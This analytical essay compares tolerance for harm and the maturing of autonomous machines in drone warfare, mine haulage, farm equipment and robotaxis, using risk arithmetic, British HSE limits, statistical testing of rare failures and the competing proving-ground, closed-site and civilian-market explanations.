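# Tolerance for harm and the path of autonomy in war, mining, farming and on public roads

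## What autonomy and tolerance for harm mean in the four sectors

An autonomous machine carries out a task, including the decisions the task calls for, without a person directing each step. Such machines have now been used long enough in war, mining, farming and on public roads to compare the four sectors. The sectors differ in how quickly the machines matured and in how much death and injury people accept from them. These differences may be connected, with autonomy arriving first where people mind its failures least. Testing this idea requires clear definitions, because people use both "autonomy" and "tolerance" loosely.

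In war the machine is the small armed drone, an aircraft that often carries an explosive charge and destroys itself along with its target. It is built to do harm, so the only harm that counts as a failure is a strike on a civilian, a soldier who has surrendered, or the operator's own side.

In autonomous haulage, mining companies use driverless trucks to carry ore and waste rock from the digging face to a crusher or dump, while a central system directs the traffic. The people at risk are mine workers, such as the drivers of smaller vehicles on the same roads and the crews who repair the trucks, and members of the public are rarely nearby.

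Autonomous farm machines include tractors, sprayers and harvesters that steer themselves across a field. The farm-safety programme of the University of Wisconsin–Madison says that a labour shortage drives interest in them, and that risk and safety problems, both real and perceived, are the limiting constraint. Its list of risks includes injury, breakdowns, cyber security and whether anyone will insure the machine. The people who could be hurt are farm workers, the farmer, and occasionally a neighbour or a child.

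The robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, is the leading example of autonomy on public roads. Its failures can hurt its passengers, as well as drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who never chose to deal with it.

### Degrees of autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from SAE, the American society of automotive engineers, and applies to cars. Its levels are 0 (the driver does everything), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation). A level 4 car drives itself only within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather, speeds, hours and traffic its makers designed it for. A level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems*, regard the domain as a key idea for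 ships, aircraft and trains as well.

A robotaxi that serves part of one city is a level 4 car. A driverless haul truck has about the same degree of autonomy, and its domain is the mine, where the roads are already mapped and a single operator controls all the traffic. A tractor with satellite steering may hold a straight line by itself while the farmer sits in the cab and looks out for obstacles, so only its steering is autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance is autonomous only in flying the last stretch to a target that a pilot has already picked.

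Johnsen and colleagues define autonomy more strictly. They call a system "autonomous" only if it can make choices free from outside influence, with some notion of "free will", and "automated" if it does exactly what its programmers specified. Few if any of these machines would meet that definition of autonomy, so the working definition given at the start fits them better.

What the person still does matters as much as what the machine does. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take a critical action without that person's approval, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A drone pilot who picks the target is in the loop for the decision to strike, and a controller who watches a fleet of haul trucks on a screen is on the loop. Neither role guarantees meaningful control. For Johnsen and colleagues, human control is meaningful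 only if a competent person is able and motivated to influence the system in the right way at the right time. Someone with a blurred picture and two seconds to intervene does not meet that standard.

### Expected harm and three ways to meet a limit

Safety engineers estimate the danger of a machine with a simple product:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

The failure rate is how often the machine does something dangerous. Exposure is the chance that someone is where the failure could hurt them, and severity is how bad the result is if it does. A driverless vehicle that works 5,000 hours a year and fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours has 0.5 dangerous failures a year. If a person is in the way one time in ten, and one in five of the people it hits dies, expected deaths are 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 per vehicle per year. If the limit is 0.001, the vehicle's expected deaths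 are ten times the limit. All these numbers, and those in the table, are illustrative.

| Approach | Dangerous failures a year | Exposure | Deaths per person hit | Expected deaths a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fail rarely | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Keep people away | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Raise the limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

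The three remedies are equal on paper, but the first is much the hardest to prove. If a fleet runs for *N* hours without a dangerous failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours therefore takes some 300,000 hours without a failure, or 60 vehicle-years in this example, whereas an inspector can check a fence in an afternoon. An operator who keeps people away, or works under a looser limit, can also use a machine that fails dangerously ten times as often as a stricter and more crowded setting would allow.

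St. Olav Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, has taken the second remedy far. Since 2006 it has used driverless carts to move medicine, food, laundry and rubbish. The carts have their own separated routes, and an operator steps in when one gets stuck. They travel at about 2 km/h, so severity is low too. Johnsen and colleagues estimate that the 21 carts cover about 42,000 km a year and have 100 to 130 minor incidents, roughly 2.4 per 1,000 km. At that rate, a car would have nearly fifty in 20,000 km, a fairly ordinary year's driving. Yet the researchers found no record of a serious crash. The hospital's statistics were poor, and they had to piece the numbers together from interviews, so the absence of serious crashes is better evidence than the exact rate.

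The same carts show a weakness in the formula. Multiplying the three factors treats them as independent, and sometimes they are not. The carts ran into forklifts because their laser sensors scanned underneath and registered free space, so the object that put someone in danger also caused the failure. The hospital hung a black rubber skirt under each forklift. Johnsen and colleagues see some similarity with the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a pale, high-sided trailer crossing the road. They suggest that a skirt might have made that trailer easier to detect, too. A hospital can fit skirts to all its forklifts, but operators of cars on public roads don't control other people's trailers.

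### Declared tolerance: the British limits

A sector's tolerance for harm is how much injury, death or damage from a technology its rules, buyers and public allow before they stop or restrict its use. Where a rule states the limit, the tolerance is *declared*. The clearest numbers come from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1986, after the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE remarked in the resulting document that this use of "tolerable" was new.

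HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to hazards of every kind. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers, except in a few unusual groups. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who are exposed to a danger for society's wider benefit. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group. Risks in between are tolerable only if those responsible assess them properly, review them, and keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

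HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in the most dangerous industries, death rates in 1999/2000 were far lower, at 1 in 12,984 for farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 14,564 for mining and quarrying. Public alarm usually prompts action well before risks reach the limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE proposes a separate limit of one in 5,000 a year for any single accident that could kill 50 people or more, because people react differently to one disaster than to fifty scattered deaths.

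None of these figures covers armed drones, and HSE notes that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. The law of armed conflict sets no comparable figure. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and leaves commanders to judge what is excessive.

### Revealed tolerance: what people put up with

*Revealed* tolerance is the harm people actually live with, whatever the rules allow. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure it from accident records, assuming that society finds an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error and that the balance lasts. Starr plotted the risk of death in various activities against their estimated benefit and drew two famous conclusions. People seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater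 than involuntary ones, and the risk they accepted seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also included a war and, assuming that society expected some long-range benefit from it, found that the risk to the population as a whole was not very different from that of dying of disease.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of the evidence for the cube law was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but Starr had counted the whole wage as payment for danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would have earned for the work alone, the relation between risk and pay was close to linear. For the other activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about six for involuntary ones, and the involuntary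 curve rested on three usable points. The two curves crossed, so there could be no single ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such number speculative. They did accept that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important in whether people take it.

A deeper objection is that people may put up with a risk without accepting it. In the 1970s a group of psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to state an acceptable level of risk for each. They generally considered current risks too high. Their estimates of existing risk were not systematically related to the benefits they saw to any great extent, which counts against the idea that society had already struck a balance between the two. The levels they called acceptable did rise with benefit, and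 qualities of the risk other than its size helped to predict the trade-off they would make. The 76 members were not a representative sample of the public, but their answers show that an accident rate does not by itself measure consent.

### The baseline death rates

Farming had the highest rate of preventable work deaths of any U.S. industry in 2024, at 20.9 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to the National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction*, which groups it with forestry, fishing and hunting. Mining, including oil and gas, came next at 13.7, and the rate for all industries was 2.9. These figures exclude homicides and suicides. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) includes them and reports a national rate of 3.3. The mining rate varies a good deal from year to year because it is based on only 89 deaths. The annual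 odds of death are about 1 in 4,800 for farming and 1 in 7,300 for mining, both well below HSE's limit for workers.

Traffic crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Its November 2026 update, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half of 2026*, gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

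Comparing deaths per worker with deaths per mile requires a rough conversion. If 100,000 vehicles drove for a full working year at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, they would cover six billion miles, and at the 2025 rate about 66 people would die. That is three times the farming figure, though it includes passengers and pedestrians as well as drivers. Averaged over some 340 million Americans, the risk of dying in a road crash is about 1 in 9,300 a year, slightly higher than the most HSE would let an industry impose on the public.

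### Why a dangerous sector is not always a tolerant one

Regulators' tolerance for harm does not follow danger. If it did, they would be most relaxed about farms and roads. But California's workplace-safety rules came to require a driver at the controls of a moving tractor, and a single bad robotaxi crash can do its operator far more damage than an ordinary fatal crash does to anyone but the victims' families. Tolerance depends a lot on who bears the harm, who agreed to it and who pays to prevent it.

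Miners take a wage for the job and know roughly what it involves, which is a weak form of consent to its risks. Otway and Cohen cite guides to industrial pay in which the hazard of a job accounts for at most a tenth of the wage. Farmers are often their own employers, so the person a tractor runs over may well be the one who bought it. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi was not paid to take the risk, did not choose to ride and had no say in the matter. That is close to what HSE calls an imposed risk, for which the limit is ten times stricter than for workers.

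*Risk Within Reason* argues that society spends too little effort on voluntary risks such as driving and gives too much weight to risks from frontier technologies, whose size is hard to estimate. It adds that society is likely to overspend on reducing a risk when the people who bear it do not share the cost. A mine owner pays both for an accident and for the fence that prevents it, and so has reason to weigh one against the other. Pedestrians pay nothing directly for a safer robotaxi, so they have little reason to stop asking for one. Drivers have to spend their own time and money to be more careful, and they tolerate tens of thousands of deaths a year.

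In war, the civilians who would gain most from a more cautious drone usually have no say over the army that flies it. That caution would put the army's own soldiers at greater risk, because the drone would miss targets and its pilots would have to stay near the front for longer.

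## The view that permissive sectors are proving grounds

An army can send a half-finished drone to the front as soon as it hits targets more often than the last model, but a robotaxi company that put a half-finished car on the road would risk its permit. One explanation for the uneven pace of autonomy is that sectors that tolerate failure serve as proving grounds, where people use an immature technology in real operations and so improve it for use elsewhere. Some people add that habits formed there spread along with the machines, so that stricter sectors come to accept risks they would once have refused. A person can accept the claim about technology without the claim about habits, and the evidence for the two differs a good deal in quality.

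### Ukraine as a laboratory

The idea is popular among people who study the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Odarchenko, a political consultant, wrote in 2026 for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that the country has become "a real-time laboratory for modern warfare". Another CEPA article describes its combat data and experience as impossible to replicate in a laboratory or peacetime exercise. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, now works at CSIS, another American think tank. Her CSIS paper, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, gives the chance to test AI in battle as one reason for the country's many advances in autonomous weapons.

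These writers mostly admire speed and realism and say little about tolerance for harm, although their argument depends on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the link explicit. It says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, but that Russia, "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", has come closest with the V2U. But Russia is fighting a large war and most Western countries are not, so its lead may owe as much to need as to loose rules.

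### From tolerance to a better machine

The process starts with early use. Bondar estimates that drones with AI guidance can often destroy a target with one or two aircraft where it used to take eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). An army that sends eight or nine drones at a target already accepts that seven or eight will fail, so it can use a new model full of bugs at once, as long as fewer drones fail with it.

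Heavy use then exposes faults. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine's forces used up an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, a fault that affects one flight in a thousand occurs about 200 times a month, often enough for engineers to spot the pattern. A company with a hundred test cars might wait years to see the same rare fault twice.

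Engineers can fix problems faster when they see them often. One of Molloy's interviewees listed what had changed within a single year of using small attack drones, including the circuit boards, software and radio frequencies. Molloy describes innovation cycles "measured in weeks rather than months or years". Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, count eight phases of drone development in four years. Simple scouting aircraft gave way to armed ones, each side learned to jam the other's radio links, and in 2024 drones appeared that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed. AI became the main field of competition in 2025. This rapid development has not produced full autonomy. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI mostly does narrow jobs such as terminal guidance, while people keep control of lethal decisions.

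Use also brings in money and data. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million in 2025. The army bought drones long before anyone had perfected them, whereas a company in a strict sector has to pay for years of testing before its first sale. In March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, according to the German broadcaster DW. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in a ministry statement that partners would train their AI on real data from modern war and Ukraine would get better autonomous systems sooner.

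### The historical case for military money

The American economist Vernon Ruttan traced a similar pattern in older technologies. His *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) concludes that military demand drove aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries "rapidly down their learning curves", meaning that costs fell quickly as makers gained experience. By 1953 the US Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and defence still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960. The armed forces also wanted a second supplier for what they bought, which spread the knowledge to new firms. Boeing doubted that early sales of a jet airliner, the future 707, would cover its development cost until the company won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker.

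Ruttan's cases are good evidence that a rich early customer helps a technology develop, but weaker evidence that a customer's tolerance for harm does. Faulty transistors in the 1950s, for example, seldom hurt anybody, and the Army contributed mainly money to the transistor's development.

Nuclear power is a better test because its failures could do great harm. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, for its first nuclear submarine. This work led directly to the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and light-water reactors became the industry standard. By the end of the 1970s, worries about safety, health and the environment had stopped the industry's expansion. Civilian use of the Navy's reactor had not led the public to share the Navy's attitude to its risks.

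Not all historians and economists accept Ruttan's account. Brauer (2007), in a *Review article* on the book, found the research too casual to support its conclusions. Ruttan himself doubted that the pattern would continue, because military purchasing had shrunk relative to the economy and defence agencies had come to prefer short-term tactical projects. He allowed one exception, a major war, and those who see Ukraine as a laboratory can argue that the war there is such a case.

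### How many miles prove a car safe

The case for learning through use is strongest when the harm is rare, because testing for rare harm in advance takes a long time. The previous section's rule for a fleet's failure rate can be used to estimate how long such testing would take.

If a machine has a probability *p* of causing a harmful event in each trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After a clean record, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

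In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, a more useful result, would require observing about 96 deaths,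 which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them much sooner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

At the 2025 death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, the distance for deaths is roughly 272 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo had almost reached that threshold by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. But the threshold applies only if there have been no deaths. By the same method, it would rise to about 430 million miles with one death and about 570 million with two. Waymo's published results combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone. Waymo says it was driving over 4 million miles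 a week in 2026, so it could cover the extra distance for one death in about nine months. The national rate is only a rough benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

Waymo collected those miles only because regulators let it carry passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and other cities before anyone could know its death rate. If they had demanded statistical proof first, the company could not have gathered it by driving. Regulators had to accept some uncertainty about deaths in order to reduce that uncertainty, even on public roads, the strictest of the four sectors.

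Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, later argued for early use in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which compares two imagined futures. If Americans could buy driverless cars in 2020 that were only 10% safer than the average driver, the cars would save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators held them back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, they would save 580,000. The model assumes that cars improve once they are on the road, so it isn't evidence that they do. Kalra and Groves also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, in which case early use might cause more deaths than it prevented. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, though RAND states that he had no influence on the research.

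### What a battlefield teaches quickly

The same arithmetic counts against the proving-ground view in one respect. Taken literally, Bondar's estimate implies that the older drone hits about one time in eight or nine and the newer one about two times in three. The older drone would then have about a 1 in 75 chance of scoring at least three hits in five flights, and the newer one about a 4 in 5 chance. Five flights are therefore enough to make a commander fairly confident that the newer drone is better.

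Rare mistakes are much harder to learn about. To show that a drone strikes the wrong person less than once in 10,000 flights, an army would need 30,000 flights with no such strike. Ukraine's forces fly that many in less than a week, but somebody would have to find out who was hit each time, and the evidence often lies behind enemy lines. Armies count misses because they lose a drone and perhaps a soldier when they miss. They have much less reason to investigate a strike on a bystander.

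Heavy use therefore makes a machine better at whatever its users measure. Ukrainian drones, for example, have got better at reaching and hitting targets. A robotaxi company needs to know how its cars behave in events that occur once in many millions of miles, such as a child running out from behind a van. Combat experience is unlikely to help much with that.

### How norms could travel

A risk norm is a shared rule or habit about how much harm is acceptable and how much human supervision a machine needs. Risk norms could pass from a permissive sector to a stricter one in four main ways.

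People and companies can carry safety standards from one sector to another. An engineer who has spent years on weapons will have a sense of how much testing is enough, and may bring it to a new job making farm robots. A company with several customers may offer them all the product it designed for the least demanding one. According to the Russian investigative site The Insider, Ukraine has become the largest testing ground for the military AI of Palantir, an American data company that also supplies the British army and Israel. These are all military or state customers, so the example shows a route between armed forces but not yet one into civilian life.

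Autonomy can also spread by precedent. Once someone has let a machine act without approval and suffered no bad consequences, others can cite the case when they want to do the same. Such precedents are most useful where the rule is vague, as it is for commanders who must judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive.

Competitors also copy each other. If one company stops paying people to watch its machines and wins customers with lower prices, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

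Finally, regulators who have to write rules for an unfamiliar machine often start from existing rules for another machine. Strict standards can spread this way too, as HSE's limits did from nuclear power to other hazards.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a guest essay by a reporter who has spent time with Ukrainian drone units, describes a "race to the bottom" in which each army responds to the other's last change. Drones make it deadly for soldiers to move in the open, so Russian troops put on civilian clothes or travel in civilian cars. This makes it harder for pilots and targeting software to tell soldiers from civilians. Ukraine responds by training its drone pilots to treat fairly ambiguous figures as threats, which puts civilians, wounded soldiers and even Ukraine's own troops in more danger. One Ukrainian guardsman told the reporter that when the enemy violates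 the norms of war, "we must respond accordingly". Standards can fall in this way even if neither army wants them to.

The essay predicts that the damage will spread abroad. NATO has opened a joint training centre with Ukraine, and Britain has a new drone that draws on lessons from the war. Oleksandra Ustinova, a Ukrainian member of parliament, tells foreign partners that a drone is "still just a toy" until someone has tested it in Ukraine.

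The reporter relies largely on interviews with soldiers and officials and gives no count of civilian deaths before and after the change in training, so we cannot tell how far standards fell. The examples from abroad concern equipment, training and tactics, and none shows a foreign army loosening its rules on harm to civilians. Some of the soldiers wanted tighter limits, including one who insisted that a person must take part in every process.

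The mechanism also depends on rivalry. An army may copy an enemy because not doing so could get its soldiers killed, and a robotaxi company may copy another for fear of losing passengers. A tractor manufacturer doesn't compete with an army, so it loses nothing when the army takes more risks. For a norm to get from the battlefield to a farm, somebody would have to bring it to a new job, cite it as a precedent or copy it into a rule.

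### What the view predicts

The proving-ground view is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It makes a prediction for each sector and for AI agents (software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision), and the record could contradict each prediction.

| Setting | What we should find if the view is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| War | Autonomy advances fastest where armies have the loosest rules | Armies with stricter rules and an equal need keep pace |
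| Mining | Early driverless trucks hurt people, and mines kept using them | Early trucks hurt almost nobody, because few people were near them |
| Farming | Driverless machines spread first where the rules allow most risk | Labour costs decide where they spread, whatever the rules |
| Public roads | Robotaxis come late and depend on technology from looser sectors | Robotaxi companies develop their own technology and take the lead |
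| AI agents | Agents first act without approval where people accept serious harm | Agents first act without approval where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo |

The predictions about mining and AI agents need care, because a machine may fail constantly without anybody having to tolerate harm. A driverless truck that breaks down on an empty road costs its owner money, and an AI agent that writes bad code wastes a few minutes before a programmer deletes the code. Both settings allow a lot of learning because the failures are minor or few people are exposed to them. Learning of this kind doesn't support the idea that accepting injuries speeds progress.

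If the claim about norms is right, a stricter sector should accept more harm or require less supervision after a technology arrives from a looser one, and there should be some trace of how this happened, such as a hire, a cited precedent or a copied rule. A city that lets robotaxis drop their safety drivers because the cars now crash less is not an example, since the cars have met its existing standard. For AI agents, a clear example would be a bank or hospital that stopped requiring a person to approve an agent's actions because armed forces had already done so, without evidence that the agent had become safer.

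## The views that closed sites or civilian markets lead instead

A mine can run driverless trucks for years without accepting more injuries, as long as it keeps people off the roads the trucks use. Many engineers who build off-road machines think this explains why mines got ahead of cities in autonomy. Other analysts credit large civilian markets, such as those for phones and cars, which pay for the chips, data and engineers that autonomous machines need. On either view, a sector's tolerance for harm has little to do with how fast its machines mature.

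### Closed sites, known routes and costly drivers

*Heavy-duty autonomy in controlled, off-road environments delivers efficiency and safety gains*, a trade article in Robotics & Automation News, makes the fullest case that closed sites lead. It argues that mines and farms have the most mature vehicle autonomy because their vehicles stay on private land, repeat the same routes and move fairly slowly, and because the owners can easily measure what they gain.

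A closed site reduces expected harm by lowering both exposure and the failure rate. Exposure falls because the operator decides who comes in. *Adopt or develop?*, from the mining research organisation Mining3, describes mines as highly regulated places where everyone has had training, unlike a city street. The failure rate falls because the machine has an easier job. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) explains that engineers can map such a place in advance, so the robot has less to recognise and fewer decisions to make. If a mine cut dangerous failures to a fifth and exposure to a tenth, expected deaths would fall by a factor of fifty, and the mine would not need a looser limit on harm.

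Safety alone doesn't persuade many buyers, though. Arthur D. Little's *Autonomous machines in the fast lane?*, a consultancy study based on more than 30 interviews, found that buyers mainly wanted lower costs. The early successes it describes include warehouse forklifts, golf-course mowers and mine trucks. Each of these machines does one simple task for long hours on a closed site, away from public roads.

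Long hours matter because the owner pays for the equipment once but saves a driver's wage every hour. Leaving out the cost of supervision:

payback time in years = extra cost of the autonomous version ÷ (hours worked a year × hourly wage saved)

If self-driving equipment adds $100,000 to a vehicle's price and a driver costs $30 an hour, a truck that works 6,000 hours a year saves $180,000 and pays back the extra cost in under seven months. A tractor that works 500 hours a year saves only $15,000 and takes almost seven years. Buyers in the Arthur D. Little study typically expected to recover their money in about two years. The mining company Rio Tinto reported that its driverless trucks worked 700 hours a year more than those with drivers, at 15% lower cost, according to the consultancy Guidehouse Insights. Farms also have a strong motive to automate, since labour can account for up to half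 of a company's costs in farming and construction, according to Axios' *Startups pivot to AVs for farming, shipping and more*, but the equipment takes much longer to pay for itself on a tractor that sits idle for most of the year.

Known routes seem to matter at least as much to autonomy as keeping the public out. Building sites keep the public out too, yet Arthur D. Little expected most construction machines to go no further than operator assistance for another 10 to 15 years. The layout of a building site keeps changing, and its machines have to work closely together. According to Construction Equipment's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Go Beyond Mining?*, Volvo's autonomous-vehicle business chose quarries and mines because the trucks there do one simple job.

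### Where the closed-site view is weak

Several of the people who make this case have a commercial interest in it. Perjohan Rosdahl, who told the magazine Assembly that quarries were a perfect place to start, ran the off-road side of the same Volvo business. In *Off-road autonomy today, self-driving cars tomorrow*, Halder (2021) recommended that the industry turn to mines and building sites, and Halder's company, SafeAI, sells autonomy for heavy machines. They may still be right. Halder's view also seems sincere, since Halder had spent years on self-driving cars before moving to heavy industry in 2017.

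A bigger problem is that supporters disagree about whether closed sites are strict. Mining3 calls mines highly regulated. Halder says that companies on private property avoid a "regulatory minefield" and set stringent safety standards of their own, and Robotics & Automation News also lists it as an advantage that boardrooms, not legislatures, make the decisions. A company that writes its own rules might accept more harm than a regulator would. A mine would then be the kind of permissive place that the proving-ground view describes. Mines may face strict general safety laws but few rules about driverless trucks, so only their injury records can show how much harm they accept.

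If autonomy advances first on closed sites, it should be hard to achieve in war. Boulanin points out that military robots have to cope with unfamiliar ground and with enemies who try to deceive them. This fits the narrow role that AI mostly plays in Ukraine. Need can explain much of the autonomy that is used there. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so the army is short of usable pilots, much as a remote mine is short of drivers.

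The Russian V2U drone is harder to reconcile with the view that closed sites lead, because nobody controls who enters the places where it flies. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

Robotaxis are a problem for the closed-site view for the opposite reason. They work among strangers under strict rules, and Waymo's have already driven enormous distances that way. Waymo maps its cities and limits where its cars go, so a defender could reply that the city is a little like a mine. But if a city full of pedestrians counts as a closed site, so does almost anywhere that autonomy works, and the view no longer explains anything.

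### Large civilian markets

Drone warfare in Ukraine depends heavily on parts made for civilians. *Drones*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI (Tollast 2025), concludes that easy access to commercial Chinese drones and components transformed the war. China supplies about 80% of the world market for small drones with several rotors, and some components cost up to ten times as much when they come from elsewhere. DJI, the Chinese market leader, said in late 2024 that farmers and others were using 400,000 of its agricultural drones. On the civilian-market view, civilian demand had already made these products cheap before the two armies used them as weapons.

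Chris Anderson was a magazine editor who went on to run the drone company 3D Robotics. In *Closing the Loop*, Anderson (2017) writes that a drone once needed nine motion sensors at $10,000 each, but that by about 2007 a $3 chip could do the job because phone makers were buying such parts in enormous numbers. He also claimed that supermarket drones had become better than military ones. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his reason is a good one. Armies can train their pilots, whereas shop customers want to press a button and see the drone fly, so manufacturers had to automate the flying.

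The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, develop mostly in the civilian economy because it has far more uses for them than an army has. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and become more valuable as people invent things to go with them. Ding and Dafoe accept Ruttan's argument that military money helped to start some of them. But they say that armies typically rely on the civilian economy after the "initial incubation", and that steam engines and electricity began commercially anyway. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for its forces to use electricity as fully as Britain's did.

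Civilian companies also have more money to spend. Boulanin cites an estimate that five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion on research and development, less than half what Microsoft or Toyota spent in a single year. A defence company usually has one customer, its own government, and seldom develops a product until that customer has promised to buy it.

### Two Russian drone companies

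Bondar finds that AI has worked best in Russian companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. ZALA Aero makes the Lancet attack drone and civilian drones that monitor pipelines and look for fires. The civilian drones use software called IRRA, which picks out faults and hazards in live video. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach to a target, and Bondar infers that this is the same software. Kronshtadt, which relied on state contracts, promoted the idea of drone swarms from 2021, but no uses in combat have been confirmed. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

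Bondar's explanation is that civilian business brings a company more varied data, faster experiments, steadier finance and a better chance of keeping its staff. Both companies supplied the same army in the same war, so Russia's tolerance for harm was the same for both and can't explain why one did better.

The comparison still covers only two companies, and Kronshtadt also had trouble with sanctions, slow development and the loss of a big investor. The evidence that ZALA's civilian software guides the Lancet is the name one soldier used for a button. Ukrainian specialists also doubted that a Lancet guided itself at the end of a much-publicised strike on a naval drone, because its flight path looked like a human pilot's.

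The label "civilian" can also be misleading. ZALA has ties to the arms maker Kalashnikov, and The Insider reports that Russian drone companies often conceal that they produce mainly for the military. According to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities, Russia is building a drone empire* (2025), state-owned defence contractors sponsor drone competitions for schoolchildren, some of whom help build or test drones with military uses. Where a company's civilian business is partly a front for military production, its success is poor evidence for the power of civilian markets.

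The history of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, is much closer to the proving-ground account of early use and quick improvement. Volunteers began building it in garages for use at the front, and the state paid for mass production after it proved effective in battle. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, compared with 400 Lancets.

Even so, the V2U relies on commercial electronics, including a computing module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in drones recovered from the battlefield. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and most of those were ordinary commercial products. Civilian markets supplied the hardware for these weapons, but Russia's decision to let a drone choose its own targets came from the war. The civilian-market view therefore explains how machines become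 able to act alone better than it explains where people first let them do so.

### What strict rules contribute

Supporters of the civilian-market view can also argue that strict rules help a technology mature, because a company that must prove its machine safe has to learn how to test it. Boulanin expected carmakers to be crucial in developing standard tests for autonomous systems, since insurers and regulators would want evidence before they accepted self-driving cars. Armies also struggle to predict how a machine will behave, and could adopt those tests.

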